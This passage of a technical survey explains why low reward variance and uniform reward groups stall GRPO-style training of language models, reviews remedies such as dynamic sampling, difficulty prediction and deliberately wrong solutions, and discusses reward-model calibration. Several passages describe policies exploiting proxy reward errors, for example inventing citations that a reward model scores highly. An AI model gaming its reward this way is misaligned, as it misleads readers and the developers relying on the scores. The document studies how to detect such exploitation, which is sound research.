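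The gradient can be small even when the policy is far from optimal. If an excellent answer scores 1, all others score 0, and the policy gives the excellent one once in 10,000 attempts, the reward variance is about 0.0001. The gradient is then very small, although almost all the possible improvement remains.

### A lower bound on training time

Razin and colleagues extend this reasoning to language models that write one token at a time. They prove that the time for the average reward on any prompt to rise by a chosen amount is at least proportional to

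(average reward variance at the start of training)^(−1/3)

where the average is over the training prompts. The bound applies to the learned reward and to the true reward alike. Its constant depends on the size of the rise, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters.

The proof shows that low reward variance makes both the initial gradient and the higher derivatives small. The higher derivatives matter because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly once the policy begins to change. The parameters therefore cannot move far in a short time, so any reward that depends on them cannot change much either.

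Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. The actual slowdown can be greater. In the saturation column of the ice example, the variance is 2,500 times smaller than before, which raises the minimum time by a factor of about 14. But every reward gap is 50 times smaller, so without a KL penalty and with very small steps, the policy takes 50 times as long to make the same progress.

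### Accurate but slow

A reward model's accuracy is the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly, so accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model can therefore rank every pair correctly while giving nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that with such a model, the true reward can rise arbitrarily slowly.

In their proof, they contrast it with a reward model that scores one good answer far above the rest and ranks nearly everything else wrongly. With 1,000 possible answers, only 0.2 per cent of pairs include the good answer, and the reward model can get every other pair wrong. The policy still improves quickly, in a time at most proportional to 1 divided by the good answer's initial probability.

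The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose one reward model scores answer A above all others, and another does the same for an equally good answer B. A policy that sometimes produces A but almost never produces B will learn quickly from the first model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes produces B but almost never A, so a single ranking of reward models cannot show which one is best for every policy.

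The theorems assume a vanishingly small learning rate and an exact gradient, whereas real training estimates the gradient from samples. The results on accuracy and on different policies also assume a "tabular" policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. The lower bound on training time does not require a tabular policy.

The theorems also describe plain policy gradient. Adam can counteract small gradients, and so can GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the scorer reliably ranks nearly tied answers, a small reward variance should therefore slow GRPO much less than the theorems suggest.

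### Experiments with more and less variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with the reward model ArmoRM as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on comparisons that ArmoRM had labelled. The proxies differed in how many of their training prompts came with answers written by the policy; the remaining prompts had answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores compressed but their ranking unchanged. All the rewards were on a common scale, so the variances in the table reflect how well each reward model separates the policy's answers, rather than differences in units.

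| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
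| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The training algorithm was RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the training reward and 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with the gain in the true reward. The best predictor of that gain was an average of variance and accuracy, with a correlation of 0.94. These coefficients are rough because there were so few reward models, one of them designed to have a low variance.

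Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. If all the runs used the same KL coefficient β, a relatively stronger KL penalty would explain part of the delay, because squeezing the scores lowers the ratio r/β.

Surprisingly, for the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. This is possibly because all five proxies in the table had a higher variance, which affects how fast the policy moves. Accuracy affects whether the policy moves in a useful direction, and in longer runs with a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall as the policy began to exploit the proxy's errors.

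Another experiment paired several policies with four public reward models. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise as much. The reward model that gave the best true reward depended on the policy, as the theory predicts. High variance is therefore not good in itself, and some of it can be harmful.

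### How often rewards of 0 and 1 tie

With a verifiable reward, the variance depends only on the policy's success rate p. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the average of r² is the same as the average of r, which is p. Hence

Var[r] = p − p² = p(1 − p)

This is largest, at 0.25, when the policy succeeds half the time, and it falls to zero at both extremes.

In practice the algorithm sees only G sampled answers. If they are independent, all of them succeed with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so

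P(uniform group) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

The formula is symmetrical, so a success rate of 10 per cent gives the same result as one of 90 per cent.

| Success rate | Variance | Uniform, G = 4 | Uniform, G = 8 | Uniform, G = 16 | Uniform, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 70% or 30% | 0.21 | 24.8% | 5.8% | 0.3% | under 0.01% |
| 90% or 10% | 0.09 | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
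| 99% or 1% | 0.0099 | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |

Larger groups help a lot when the success rate is 90 per cent, but very little when it is 99 per cent. When the success rate is 1 per cent, only about one in 13 groups of eight contains a success, or one such group for every 104 answers.

The share of uniform groups depends on how the success rate varies across prompts, as well as on its average. If the policy succeeds half the time on every prompt, 0.8 per cent of groups of eight are uniform. If it succeeds 99 per cent of the time on half the prompts and 1 per cent of the time on the rest, 92 per cent of groups are uniform, even though the average reward is still 0.5 and the reward curve looks the same.

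### Uniform groups in training logs

Yu and colleagues examined the log of a standard GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight answers. Rewards did not vary in 9,922 of its 16,882 training steps (58.8 per cent). The share rose from 53.6 per cent early in training to 61.0 in the middle and 61.8 at the end. The steps without variation used more than 46 million tokens, or about 580 per answer if each step held a single group. That is a plausible length for answers to such problems, so the figures probably describe individual groups. They do not show how many of these groups were all right and how many were all wrong.

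He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, track the share of groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below one millionth, which they call the Advantage Collapse Rate. They trained six models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, again with groups of eight, on 500 problems of intermediate difficulty, selected to avoid groups with uniform rewards. Even so, the average rate ranged from 28 per cent for the largest model to 45 per cent for the smallest. For a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, the answers were all wrong in 24.8 per cent of groups and all right in 15.2 per cent.

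Whether a prompt's answers all receive the same reward because they succeed or because they fail depends on the task. In the tool-calling runs of Liu, Qian and colleagues, only about 20 per cent of prompts gave any signal, and most of the others earned the maximum reward on every answer. In mathematics, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Train Less, Learn More* that more than 35 per cent of prompts had no correct answer in runs with 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models. They calculate that if a share p₀ of prompts has no correct answer, a run needs 1/(1 − p₀) times as many prompts to fill a batch with the rest. At 35 per cent, that is 1.54 times as many.

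Uniform groups can be rare early in training. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) followed three models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with groups of 4 and 16. Almost every prompt gave a usable advantage at first, and this changed only later. Xiong and colleagues found that the share of zero advantages approached 100 per cent increasingly often late in training.

*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which studied agents that operate phone apps, explains the rise better than *What Broke & Why* does. The policy becomes more deterministic during training, and coarse rewards then give its similar answers the same score. A prompt with a 70 per cent success rate can move to 100, and one with 30 per cent can move to zero. Rewards need not be binary for this to happen. The agents also had many groups with small but nonzero reward differences, with a standard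 deviation below 0.01, and the problem in those groups is mostly noise. *What Broke & Why* attributes the rise to easy prompts becoming all right while hard ones stay all wrong, which leaves fewer prompts with mixed results. This is incomplete, because a policy that starts to solve some of the hard prompts also creates new prompts with mixed results.

### Uniform groups and weaker results

He and colleagues tested whether the early share of uniform groups predicts how well a run ends. They compared 245 configurations, made up of five model sizes, seven levels of difficulty and seven group sizes. The correlation between the average share over the first 100 steps and final accuracy on MATH-500 was −0.785, and the best-fitting line was

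final accuracy = 51.4 − 29.6 × early share of uniform groups

A run with 20 per cent uniform groups should therefore end at about 45.5 per cent accuracy, and a run with 40 per cent should end at about 39.6 per cent. The line accounts for 62 per cent of the variation in final accuracy between runs.

This makes the measure a useful warning, and it requires no extra computation. It is weaker evidence that uniform groups caused the poor results. A small model fails more problems, which produces more all-wrong groups, and it would probably end with a lower score even if every group were informative. A better test of cause is to restore differences between rewards while keeping the model and prompts the same.

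Zhang and colleagues removed some of these differences by comparing two versions of GRPO at the same points in training. They divided each version's test score by the better of the two scores at that point to remove the general improvement over time. The correlation between the share of all-wrong prompts and this relative score was −0.86. But a better policy solves more problems and so has fewer all-wrong prompts, which would produce a negative correlation by itself. Neighbouring checkpoints of a run also resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent checkpoints would.

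Very hard problems can also do harm when they produce a training signal. "Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty" reports on three models trained only on problems that the untrained model had failed eight times out of eight. Their average benchmark scores were 5.75, 11.24 and 1.07 points lower than after training on all the problems. Groups with only wrong answers provide no training signal, so the damage more likely came from the rare groups with a success. Many of those successes rested on guesses, shortcuts or faulty reference answers, and group normalisation gives a lone success a large advantage. When a model starts earning rewards on a task it used to fail, those rewards therefore need checking before anyone counts them as progress.

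### What a uniform group still does

A group with identical rewards can still affect the policy through the KL penalty. To isolate this effect, the same paper collected 190 MATH problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. When the model trained on these problems, the advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the updates.

The KL penalty has no gradient while the policy is identical to its reference model, so it starts pulling the policy back only after other prompts have changed it. On a mastered prompt that the reference model often got wrong, this pull can slowly lower the success rate until a wrong answer appears in a group and the reward raises the rate again. On a prompt that the policy always fails, nothing opposes the pull. In their GRPO runs, He and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, so groups whose answers all received the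 same reward contributed nothing.

Uniform groups also make the batch's gradient noisier relative to its signal. If 60 per cent of a batch of 512 groups are uniform, only about 205 provide a learning signal, and the average gradient is 40 per cent of what it would be if all the groups were mixed. Adam can restore most of the update's size, but the noise is still about 1.6 times as large relative to the signal.

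### Rewards that saturate in stages

When a reward has several parts, one can saturate while others still separate good answers from bad. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to review scientific papers. The reward was the sum of five parts: format, a reasonable number of literature searches, citations that match the reference list, references the model had retrieved, and similarity to a human review. The table gives average rewards. The similarity figures are approximate because they are calculated from the average raw scores.

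| Part of the reward | Before training | After 100 steps | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format (maximum 1.5) | 1.49 | at or near the maximum | 1.50 |
| Literature searches (maximum 1) | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Consistent citations | −0.93 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| References actually retrieved | −0.82 | still rising | 0.86 |
| Similarity to a human review (maximum 2) | −0.46 | still rising | −0.18 |

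The model already followed the format before training, and it learned the search rule within 100 steps. Citation consistency then levelled off below its maximum, which Su and colleagues attribute to rare formatting cases. The model took much longer to stop inventing references, because it had to learn which claims its search results could support.

The total reward levelled off at about 3.97 by steps 700 to 800, and Su and colleagues suggest that the policy had largely exhausted the available signal. The similarity reward, the only part that concerns the substance of the review, was still far below its limit of 2. A good review that makes different points from the human one may never score near 2, so the remaining gap is hard to interpret. Human annotators preferred the trained model's reviews to human-written ones in 85 per cent of comparisons, up from 80 per cent before training. This gain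 was modest compared with the large rise in the citation rewards.

The training algorithm normalised the total reward within each group of answers. Once every answer in a group had full marks for format and searches, those parts of the reward cancelled out, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarged the remaining differences in the other parts. This probably helped the slower parts to keep improving, though no experiment tested it.

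Su and colleagues kept the saturated parts in the reward because they expected the model to lose its format and search habits without them. A saturated part affects the update again as soon as one answer in a group breaks the rule it checks. If seven reviews in a group of eight have the same total and the eighth scores lower only because it omits a required section, the eighth review's advantage is −2.65.

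## Restoring a signal on saturated tasks

When all the sampled answers to a prompt receive the same reward, they give the policy no signal, but the prompt may still be useful. The training program can replace the prompt, sample more or different answers to it, or change the task until the policy sometimes fails. It can also alter the rewards or advantages directly. All these methods can produce non-zero advantages, though some make the policy worse.

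### Discarding uniform groups

The simplest remedy is to discard groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong and sample replacements. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, calls this dynamic sampling. The system samples and checks 16 answers to each prompt, keeps only prompts with both correct and wrong answers, and updates the policy once it has collected 512 such prompts.

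DAPO has no KL penalty, so uniform groups contribute nothing to the update, and discarding them leaves the update's average direction unchanged. Filling the batch with informative groups instead makes the update less noisy but requires more sampling. If 60 per cent of groups are uniform, filling the batch takes about 20,480 answers instead of 8,192.

*DAPO* argues that the delay can be smaller than these numbers suggest. When every machine must finish before the update, the few longest answers determine how long sampling takes, so extra answers may add little time. In tests with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, training with dynamic sampling reached the same performance sooner than training without it. Dynamic sampling also raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50 per cent, the largest gain from any of the system's five changes to GRPO, but the developers added it last, so the gain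 may depend on the other four. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so 8 points is between two and three problems.

### Predicting difficulty before sampling

A program can avoid generating uniform groups if it predicts which prompts will produce them. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with BERT, a small language model that estimates the policy's success rate from the question. BERT learns from the groups that the training run already produces. It also learns to predict how improbable the question's wording is under the policy, and a ranking term in its loss keeps its success-rate estimates from clustering around the average.

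The method, called DEPO, trains the estimator for the first 100 steps without filtering any questions. After that, the policy answers only questions with an estimated success rate between 20 and 80 per cent. This filter excluded about 41 per cent of the candidates. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Accuracy | GPU-hours |
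|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.9% | 528 |
| DAPO | 39.8% | 905 |
| DEPO | 39.4% | 530 |
| DAPO with DEPO in place of dynamic sampling | 40.3% | 530 |

The two versions of DAPO give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in how they choose prompts. The estimator cut computing time by 41 per cent without losing accuracy. The extra answers did cause a delay on this system, where sampling took 192 seconds per step with dynamic sampling and 103 with DEPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, DEPO beat GRPO by only 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5 points on three training sets. Zhao and colleagues found the smallest gain on the set where most problems already suited the model.

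The filter also discards many useful prompts. A question with a 15 per cent success rate falls outside the band, but a group of eight answers to it contains both successes and failures 73 per cent of the time. Because the estimator learns only from questions that the policy answers, it gets no direct evidence when a question rejected as too hard becomes solvable. Letting through a few rejected questions at random would provide that evidence.

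### More answers and more varied answers

The program can sample more answers to a prompt instead of dropping it. AERO (Adaptive Efficient Rollout Optimization), by Zhang and colleagues, has a budget of 16 answers per prompt and first samples eight. If all eight fail, it samples two more at a time until one succeeds or the shared budget runs out. If some but fewer than half succeed, it keeps the successes and only some of the failures.

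AERO trains on an average of about 4.6 answers per prompt, compared with 16 under GRPO. Zhang and colleagues report that this cut total computation by 48 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 47 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter one, with slightly better final accuracy. The extra sampling raised the share of prompts with at least one success by 26 per cent.

A method that stops at the first success may end up training on one success and one failure for a problem that the policy solves only 5 per cent of the time, as if the success rate were 50 per cent. It also gives considerable weight to lone successes on very hard problems, and these successes are often unreliable.

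Varied answers make uniform groups less likely. PPO and GRPO normally stop reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20 per cent in an update. A token with a probability of 1 per cent can therefore reach only 1.2 per cent, while the limit has no effect on one that starts at 90 per cent. *DAPO* reports that answers in some groups became nearly identical under this limit. Raising it to 28 per cent kept the answers more varied, and accuracy on AIME rose from 36 to 38 per cent.

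Raising the sampling temperature also increases variety, because it makes unlikely tokens more probable. But a policy that has mastered a problem may then write eight different correct solutions, which all receive the same reward.

### Training on problems the model already solves

Yang, Wang and colleagues (*Save Your Saturated Data*, 2026) tested whether a model can still learn from problems it has mastered. From MATH, they kept about 4,300 problems that the base model had solved in all eight attempts. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these problems alone for two epochs, with groups of eight. Each run changed one aspect of the prompts, sampling, rewards or advantages. The table gives the average score on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, general reasoning and instruction following.

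| What changed | Method | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | No training | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| – | Plain GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Prompts | Irrelevant information added | 28.05 | 39.26 |
| Prompts | Problems rephrased | 27.41 | 37.35 |
| Sampling | Temperature of 1.5 instead of 1 | 29.74 | 38.05 |
| Sampling | Mixed-CUTS | 30.91 | 36.79 |
| Sampling | Two deliberately wrong answers | 31.53 | 41.22 |
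| Rewards | Reward-model score added | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| Rewards | Judge's score for reasoning added | 30.01 | 38.23 |
| Rewards | Judge's score for diversity added | 27.97 | 35.11 |
| Advantages | Two zero rewards added | 29.15 | 32.90 |
| Advantages | Three zero rewards added | 30.70 | 35.87 |

Mixed-CUTS is an earlier method that chooses tokens more evenly after the opening of an answer. Three runs of plain GRPO on the smaller model, with different random seeds, scored between 28.93 and 29.74, so differences of less than a point mean little.

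Plain GRPO raised the larger model's average by 3 points and its score on AIME 2025 from 13.1 to 27.4, although it would have learned nothing from the rewards if every group had stayed uniform. Some groups probably became mixed because eight successes in a row do not prove that a model can solve a problem reliably. If the true success rate on a selected problem is 90 per cent, more than half of later groups will still contain both successes and failures.

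The share of selected problems that give a mixed group at the next attempt depends on the success rates before selection. If those rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share would be 47 per cent. The true share was probably lower, since many MATH problems are easy for these models. Most of these mixed groups would contain a single wrong answer, with an advantage of −2.65, so plain GRPO was probably already learning from occasional mistakes.

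The most successful method adds such mistakes deliberately. The program prompts the policy to solve the problem as a student with one subtle, plausible misconception would, without mentioning the misconception, and to finish with a wrong answer. Two of these solutions replace two of the eight ordinary ones in the group. If the other six are correct, each has an advantage of 0.58, and each wrong solution has an advantage of −1.73. The group size doesn't change, so the only extra sampling is to identify the mastered problems.

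The method beat plain GRPO by 2.60 points on the smaller model and 2.48 on the larger. The smaller model's gain held up across three seeds, with averages of 32.04 for the method and 29.38 for plain GRPO.

The two models improved in different areas. On the four mathematics benchmarks, the smaller model gained an average of 2.9 points over plain GRPO, while the larger one lost 0.1. The larger model's gains came mostly from instruction following and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where it scored 40.4. Plain GRPO had lowered its score there from 38.9 to 31.3, so much of the benefit for the larger model was avoiding damage outside mathematics.

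The other results suggest that variety alone is not enough. Rephrasing the problems left both models below plain GRPO. So did rewarding answers for differing from each other, which also left the larger model below its untrained score. The higher temperature helped only the smaller model. The reward model did better, though the policy can exploit a learned score. But a quality signal also has to be reliable. The judge of reasoning was an 8-billion-parameter model, and its scores did not help the larger policy.

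Imitating a stronger model did not help either. Models trained on solutions by Qwen3-8B scored 27.51 and 35.62, slightly below the untrained models.

Yang and colleagues also trained on mixtures of mastered and ordinary problems, which is closer to normal training, where only some groups have uniform rewards. They added wrong solutions only to the mastered problems. The method beat plain GRPO by 1.81 to 3.09 points at every proportion tested, including a mixture with only 40 per cent mastered problems.

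In another run, the program checked every 10 steps for newly mastered problems and started adding wrong solutions to those too. By step 80 it had found 443 more, and accuracy on AIME 2025 had risen from 22.1 to 32.7 per cent. It is unclear how much the repeated checks contributed to the rise, because there was no matching run that did not add wrong solutions to the new problems.

### When a non-zero advantage does harm

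A program can also create a wrong answer by replacing only the final answer of a correct solution. The group's rewards vary as they do with a fully wrong solution, but the negative advantage falls mostly on correct reasoning. Yang and colleagues found that this lowered the average to 27.70 for the smaller model and 33.38 for the larger, below both plain GRPO and no training. The larger model's score on AIME 2025 fell to 4.0. A third version gave the policy the beginning of a solution and told it to continue to a chosen wrong answer. It scored 30.29 and 37.31, between the other two methods.

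Zero-padding creates an advantage without any wrong text at all. When the program calculates the mean and standard deviation of a uniform group, it includes k imaginary answers with a reward of zero. Each of the G correct answers then has an advantage of

A = √[k(G + k − 1)/(G(G + k))]

(This version calculates the variance by dividing by one less than the number of rewards.) The advantage grows with k, but it is the same for every correct answer, and the imaginary answers have no text for the policy to avoid. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

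| Zeros added | Advantage of each correct answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 0 | 38.74 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 36.60 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 32.90 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 35.87 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 32.36 |

Every padded run did worse than plain GRPO, and the runs with two and eight zeros ended below the untrained model's 35.76. This contradicts the idea that any non-zero advantage helps.

The policy-gradient formula suggests why. Let p be the policy's success rate on a prompt. Averaged over correct answers only, the direction of the update is

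Σ [π(y)/p] ∇ log π(y) = (1/p) Σ ∇π(y) = ∇p/p

where the sums run over the correct answers. An equal push on all of them therefore does tend to raise the success rate, as long as the policy still makes mistakes. As p approaches 1, less improvement remains and this average shrinks towards zero. The push from each sampled answer does not shrink in the same way, so the update becomes mostly noise and favours whichever correct solutions happened to come up.

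On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, padding with three zeros beat plain GRPO by 1.8 points. The smaller model may have had more mistakes left to correct on its selected problems, which would fit this explanation. No experiment measured success rates precisely enough to confirm it.

AERO faces the same difficulty when all the answers in a group still have the same reward after the extra sampling. It then replaces the group mean with (c + 1)/(n + 2), where c is the number of successes in n answers. If all eight answers in a group are correct, this estimate is 0.9, so each scores 0.1 above the baseline. Unlike an arbitrary number of zeros, the estimate has a statistical justification, because it allows for failures that a small sample missed. But every answer still gets the same advantage, so the method cannot distinguish a good solution from a lucky one.

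### Rewriting tasks as the policy improves

A program can also make a mastered task harder, provided it can still determine the right answer. *VICO* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to do this for questions about images. For a chart, this rewriter receives the image, the question, the underlying table of numbers and the policy's current success rate. It proposes a change, such as adding bars with similar values, and an ordinary program redraws the chart. If the answer was a single cell of the table, the program looks up the new value. Otherwise the numbers stay the same and only the chart's appearance changes.

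The policy then answers the new question eight times, and these answers serve two purposes. They train the policy with GRPO, and their success rate q determines the rewriter's reward:

exp(−4(q − 0.5)²)

This reward is 1 when the policy succeeds half the time and 0.37 when it always succeeds or always fails. The rewriter learns only from edits with a success rate between 0.35 and 0.65. With eight attempts, that means three, four or five successes, all of which give a reward of at least 0.94. In effect, the program selects edits of medium difficulty and trains the rewriter to produce more like them.

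Lu and colleagues started from 2,000 charts and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, which scored 76.90 per cent on the ChartQA test. They alternated between rewriting and training for five rounds.

| Round | ChartQA accuracy | Change in points | Average success rate on edited charts | Edits within the target band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.24% | +8.34 | 62% | 53.4% |
| 2 | 87.50% | +2.26 | 50% | 29.5% |
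| 3 | 88.47% | +0.97 | 50% | 21.2% |
| 4 | 89.12% | +0.65 | 39% | 20.5% |
| 5 | 88.94% | −0.18 | 38% | 11.1% |

Almost all the improvement came in the first two rounds, and the levelling off after that is clear. The small fall in round five is not evidence of a real decline, because repeating the first round of a similar run with three seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

Training on the original charts with GRPO reached 83.8 per cent, which accounts for 6.9 of the 12.2 points gained by round four. Rewriting the charts added the other 5.3. Training on charts that a stronger image model had edited in advance, without adjusting to the policy, reached only 81.9 per cent. This supports rewriting tasks as the policy changes, although the charts edited in advance may also have had less reliable answers.

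Lu and colleagues attribute the levelling off to a trade-off. Edits that bring the success rate down to 50 per cent give the strongest signal, but as the policy improves, these edits have to become more extreme, which makes the charts less natural. Their model implies that the best target success rate rises from 50 per cent towards the rate on unedited charts, which was 89 per cent in round five. They cite the later success rates as confirmation, but those rates fell from 50 to 38 per cent, apparently because the rewriter made the tasks too hard.

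The averages also hide a return of saturation. In round three the average success rate was exactly on target, but only about a fifth of the edits were in the target band, because the rewriter was producing some charts that were easy for the policy and others that it mostly failed. The share of mixed groups would be a better check on a task generator than the average success rate.

Some of the failures may come from wrong answer labels. Suppose a question asks for the highest value in a chart, and the rewriter adds a taller bar. The program still looks up the bar that used to be highest, so it would mark a correct answer as wrong. The training can tolerate some such errors. When Lu and colleagues deliberately corrupted a fifth of the first round's data, average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell by less than a point. But errors would do more harm in later rounds if they made up a growing share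 of the hard tasks.

Rewriting can also make tasks easier. The policy initially succeeded on 21 per cent of questions about photographs, and the first round of edits raised this to 65 per cent by changing parts of the image that did not affect the answer. The method has substantial requirements, though. The rewriter first had to learn from edits written by GPT-5, and without that preparation the policy reached only 78.6 per cent on ChartQA. Training the policy for four rounds took about 305 GPU-hours.

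### Larger models and open-ended tasks

DAPO's 32-billion-parameter run is the largest of these experiments. The others used models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the evidence at the top of that range is weak. When Yang and colleagues added wrong solutions to the training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, its average score was 25.63, compared with 24.97 under plain GRPO. That difference is within the variation between seeds on their smallest model. Mixed-CUTS, which had done well on the smallest model, lowered the Llama model's average to 17.35.

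All of these methods were developed on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics. Yang and colleagues consider it unclear whether their results carry over to open-ended tasks. A policy asked to write a bad essay could easily produce one, but its faults might be so obvious that learning to avoid them would not help a policy that already writes competent essays. Comparing a competent essay with a slightly worse one would be more useful, but the scorer must be able to tell them apart, which is hardest when both score near the top.

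## Miscalibration at high scores and retraining the reward model

A reward model is often least reliable near the top of its range, because the comparisons it was trained on contain few excellent answers. Reinforcement learning makes this worse by moving the policy towards whatever scores highest. Developers can retrain the reward model on comparisons of the policy's new answers, or keep the model and correct its scores against observed outcomes. In both cases, they first need to measure how closely the scores match people's choices.

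### Measuring calibration

The test uses pairs of answers that people have compared but the reward model did not see in training. The tester sorts the pairs into bands by the gap between their two scores, then compares how often people preferred the higher-scoring answer in each band with the rate the Bradley-Terry formula predicts.

Suppose true rewards correctly predict how often readers prefer one text to another, and a reward model returns exactly twice those rewards. The model ranks every pair correctly, but its scores imply far more agreement among readers than there is.

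| Score gap | Number of pairs | Implied preference rate | Observed preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 62% | 56% |
| 1 | 300 | 73% | 62% |
| 2 | 200 | 88% | 73% |
| 3 | 100 | 95% | 82% |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average difference between the predicted and observed rates, weighted by the number of pairs in each band. Here it is 10 percentage points, and halving every score would reduce it to zero without changing any ranking. Small bands make the figure noisy. In a band of 100 pairs, an observed rate of 82 per cent is typically off by about 4 points.

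Miscalibration that stretches every gap between scores by the same factor does no more harm than any other change of scale. It is more serious when it inflates the scores of only some kinds of answer, because the policy can then move towards those answers.

If a scorer's output is meant as a probability of success, the tester sorts individual answers into bands by score and compares each band's average score with its share of correct answers. A low calibration error is not enough. If 60 per cent of all answers are correct, a scorer that gives every answer 0.6 has a calibration error of zero, but it also makes every advantage zero. The tester can detect this fault with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). The constant scorer gets 0.24, and a perfect one gets 0.

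A single Bradley-Terry score has an arbitrary offset, so it is not a probability of success. Agnihotri and Kapoor converted the scores of a Skywork reward model into probabilities with the logistic function and got 0.90 where the true success rate was 0.47.

### How a change of policy breaks calibration

Suppose a reward model cannot distinguish real sources from invented ones and adds 1 point for any citation. Readers prefer an answer with a real citation over an uncited answer 80 per cent of the time. If the citation is invented, they prefer the cited answer 45 per cent of the time. In the reward model's training data, 80 per cent of the citations were real, so readers preferred the cited answer 73 per cent of the time (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 45), which is the rate that a 1-point gap implies.

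The policy then learns that citations earn reward and adds them everywhere, until only 10 per cent of them are real. Readers now prefer the cited answer about 49 per cent of the time, but the reward model still predicts 73 per cent. Repeating the calibration test on the old answers would still give a perfect result, so the error would show up only in a test on the current policy's answers.

### Anthropic's preference models

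*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem during the training of an early assistant at Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked to language models, mostly with 52 billion parameters, and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The first two batches of data contained about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

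The reward models, which the paper calls preference models, had up to 52 billion parameters. On held-out comparisons, those trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated. Those trained on both kinds of data were slightly underconfident, meaning that people preferred the higher-scoring reply a little more often than the gap in scores implied. The researchers left out pairs on which the crowdworker's preference was weakest, so these results apply only to fairly clear preferences. Including those pairs would probably have moved the observed rates closer to 50 per cent.

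Bai and colleagues tested the reward models on pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, and accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They give three explanations: sophisticated replies may be harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring replies tend to have similar scores, which makes it harder to pick the better one.

The last explanation involves no fault in the reward model. Even a perfectly calibrated model is right only 62 per cent of the time when two scores differ by 0.5. Lower accuracy alone does not establish Bai and colleagues' conclusion that calibration gets worse at high scores. A calibration test limited to high-scoring pairs would give more direct evidence.

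Some errors were clearly faults. On a test question about how the US presidential election works, the reward models strongly preferred a fluent explanation with wrong figures for the number of electors over a reply that admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. A person had written the explanation, and the reward models had been trained only on replies by language models, so it was probably unlike anything in their training data.

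### Checking one reward model with another

To find out when a policy starts to exploit errors in its reward model, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against one model and scored the policies' replies with the other. They also subtracted each model's mean score on a set of held-out replies from its scores, because the two models had different offsets.

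The two scores agreed closely at first. After about 150,000 training samples they diverged, and the model used for training gave the higher scores. The policy had apparently begun to exploit errors that only this model made. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually received low scores from a 52-billion-parameter model.

This check needs no new human labels and can run throughout training. But it misses any errors that both reward models share, and the two halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers and language models. In the citation example, both reward models would add a point for an invented source. Divergence is therefore good evidence of a problem, but continued agreement does not rule one out.

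### Harmlessness scores at the edge of the data

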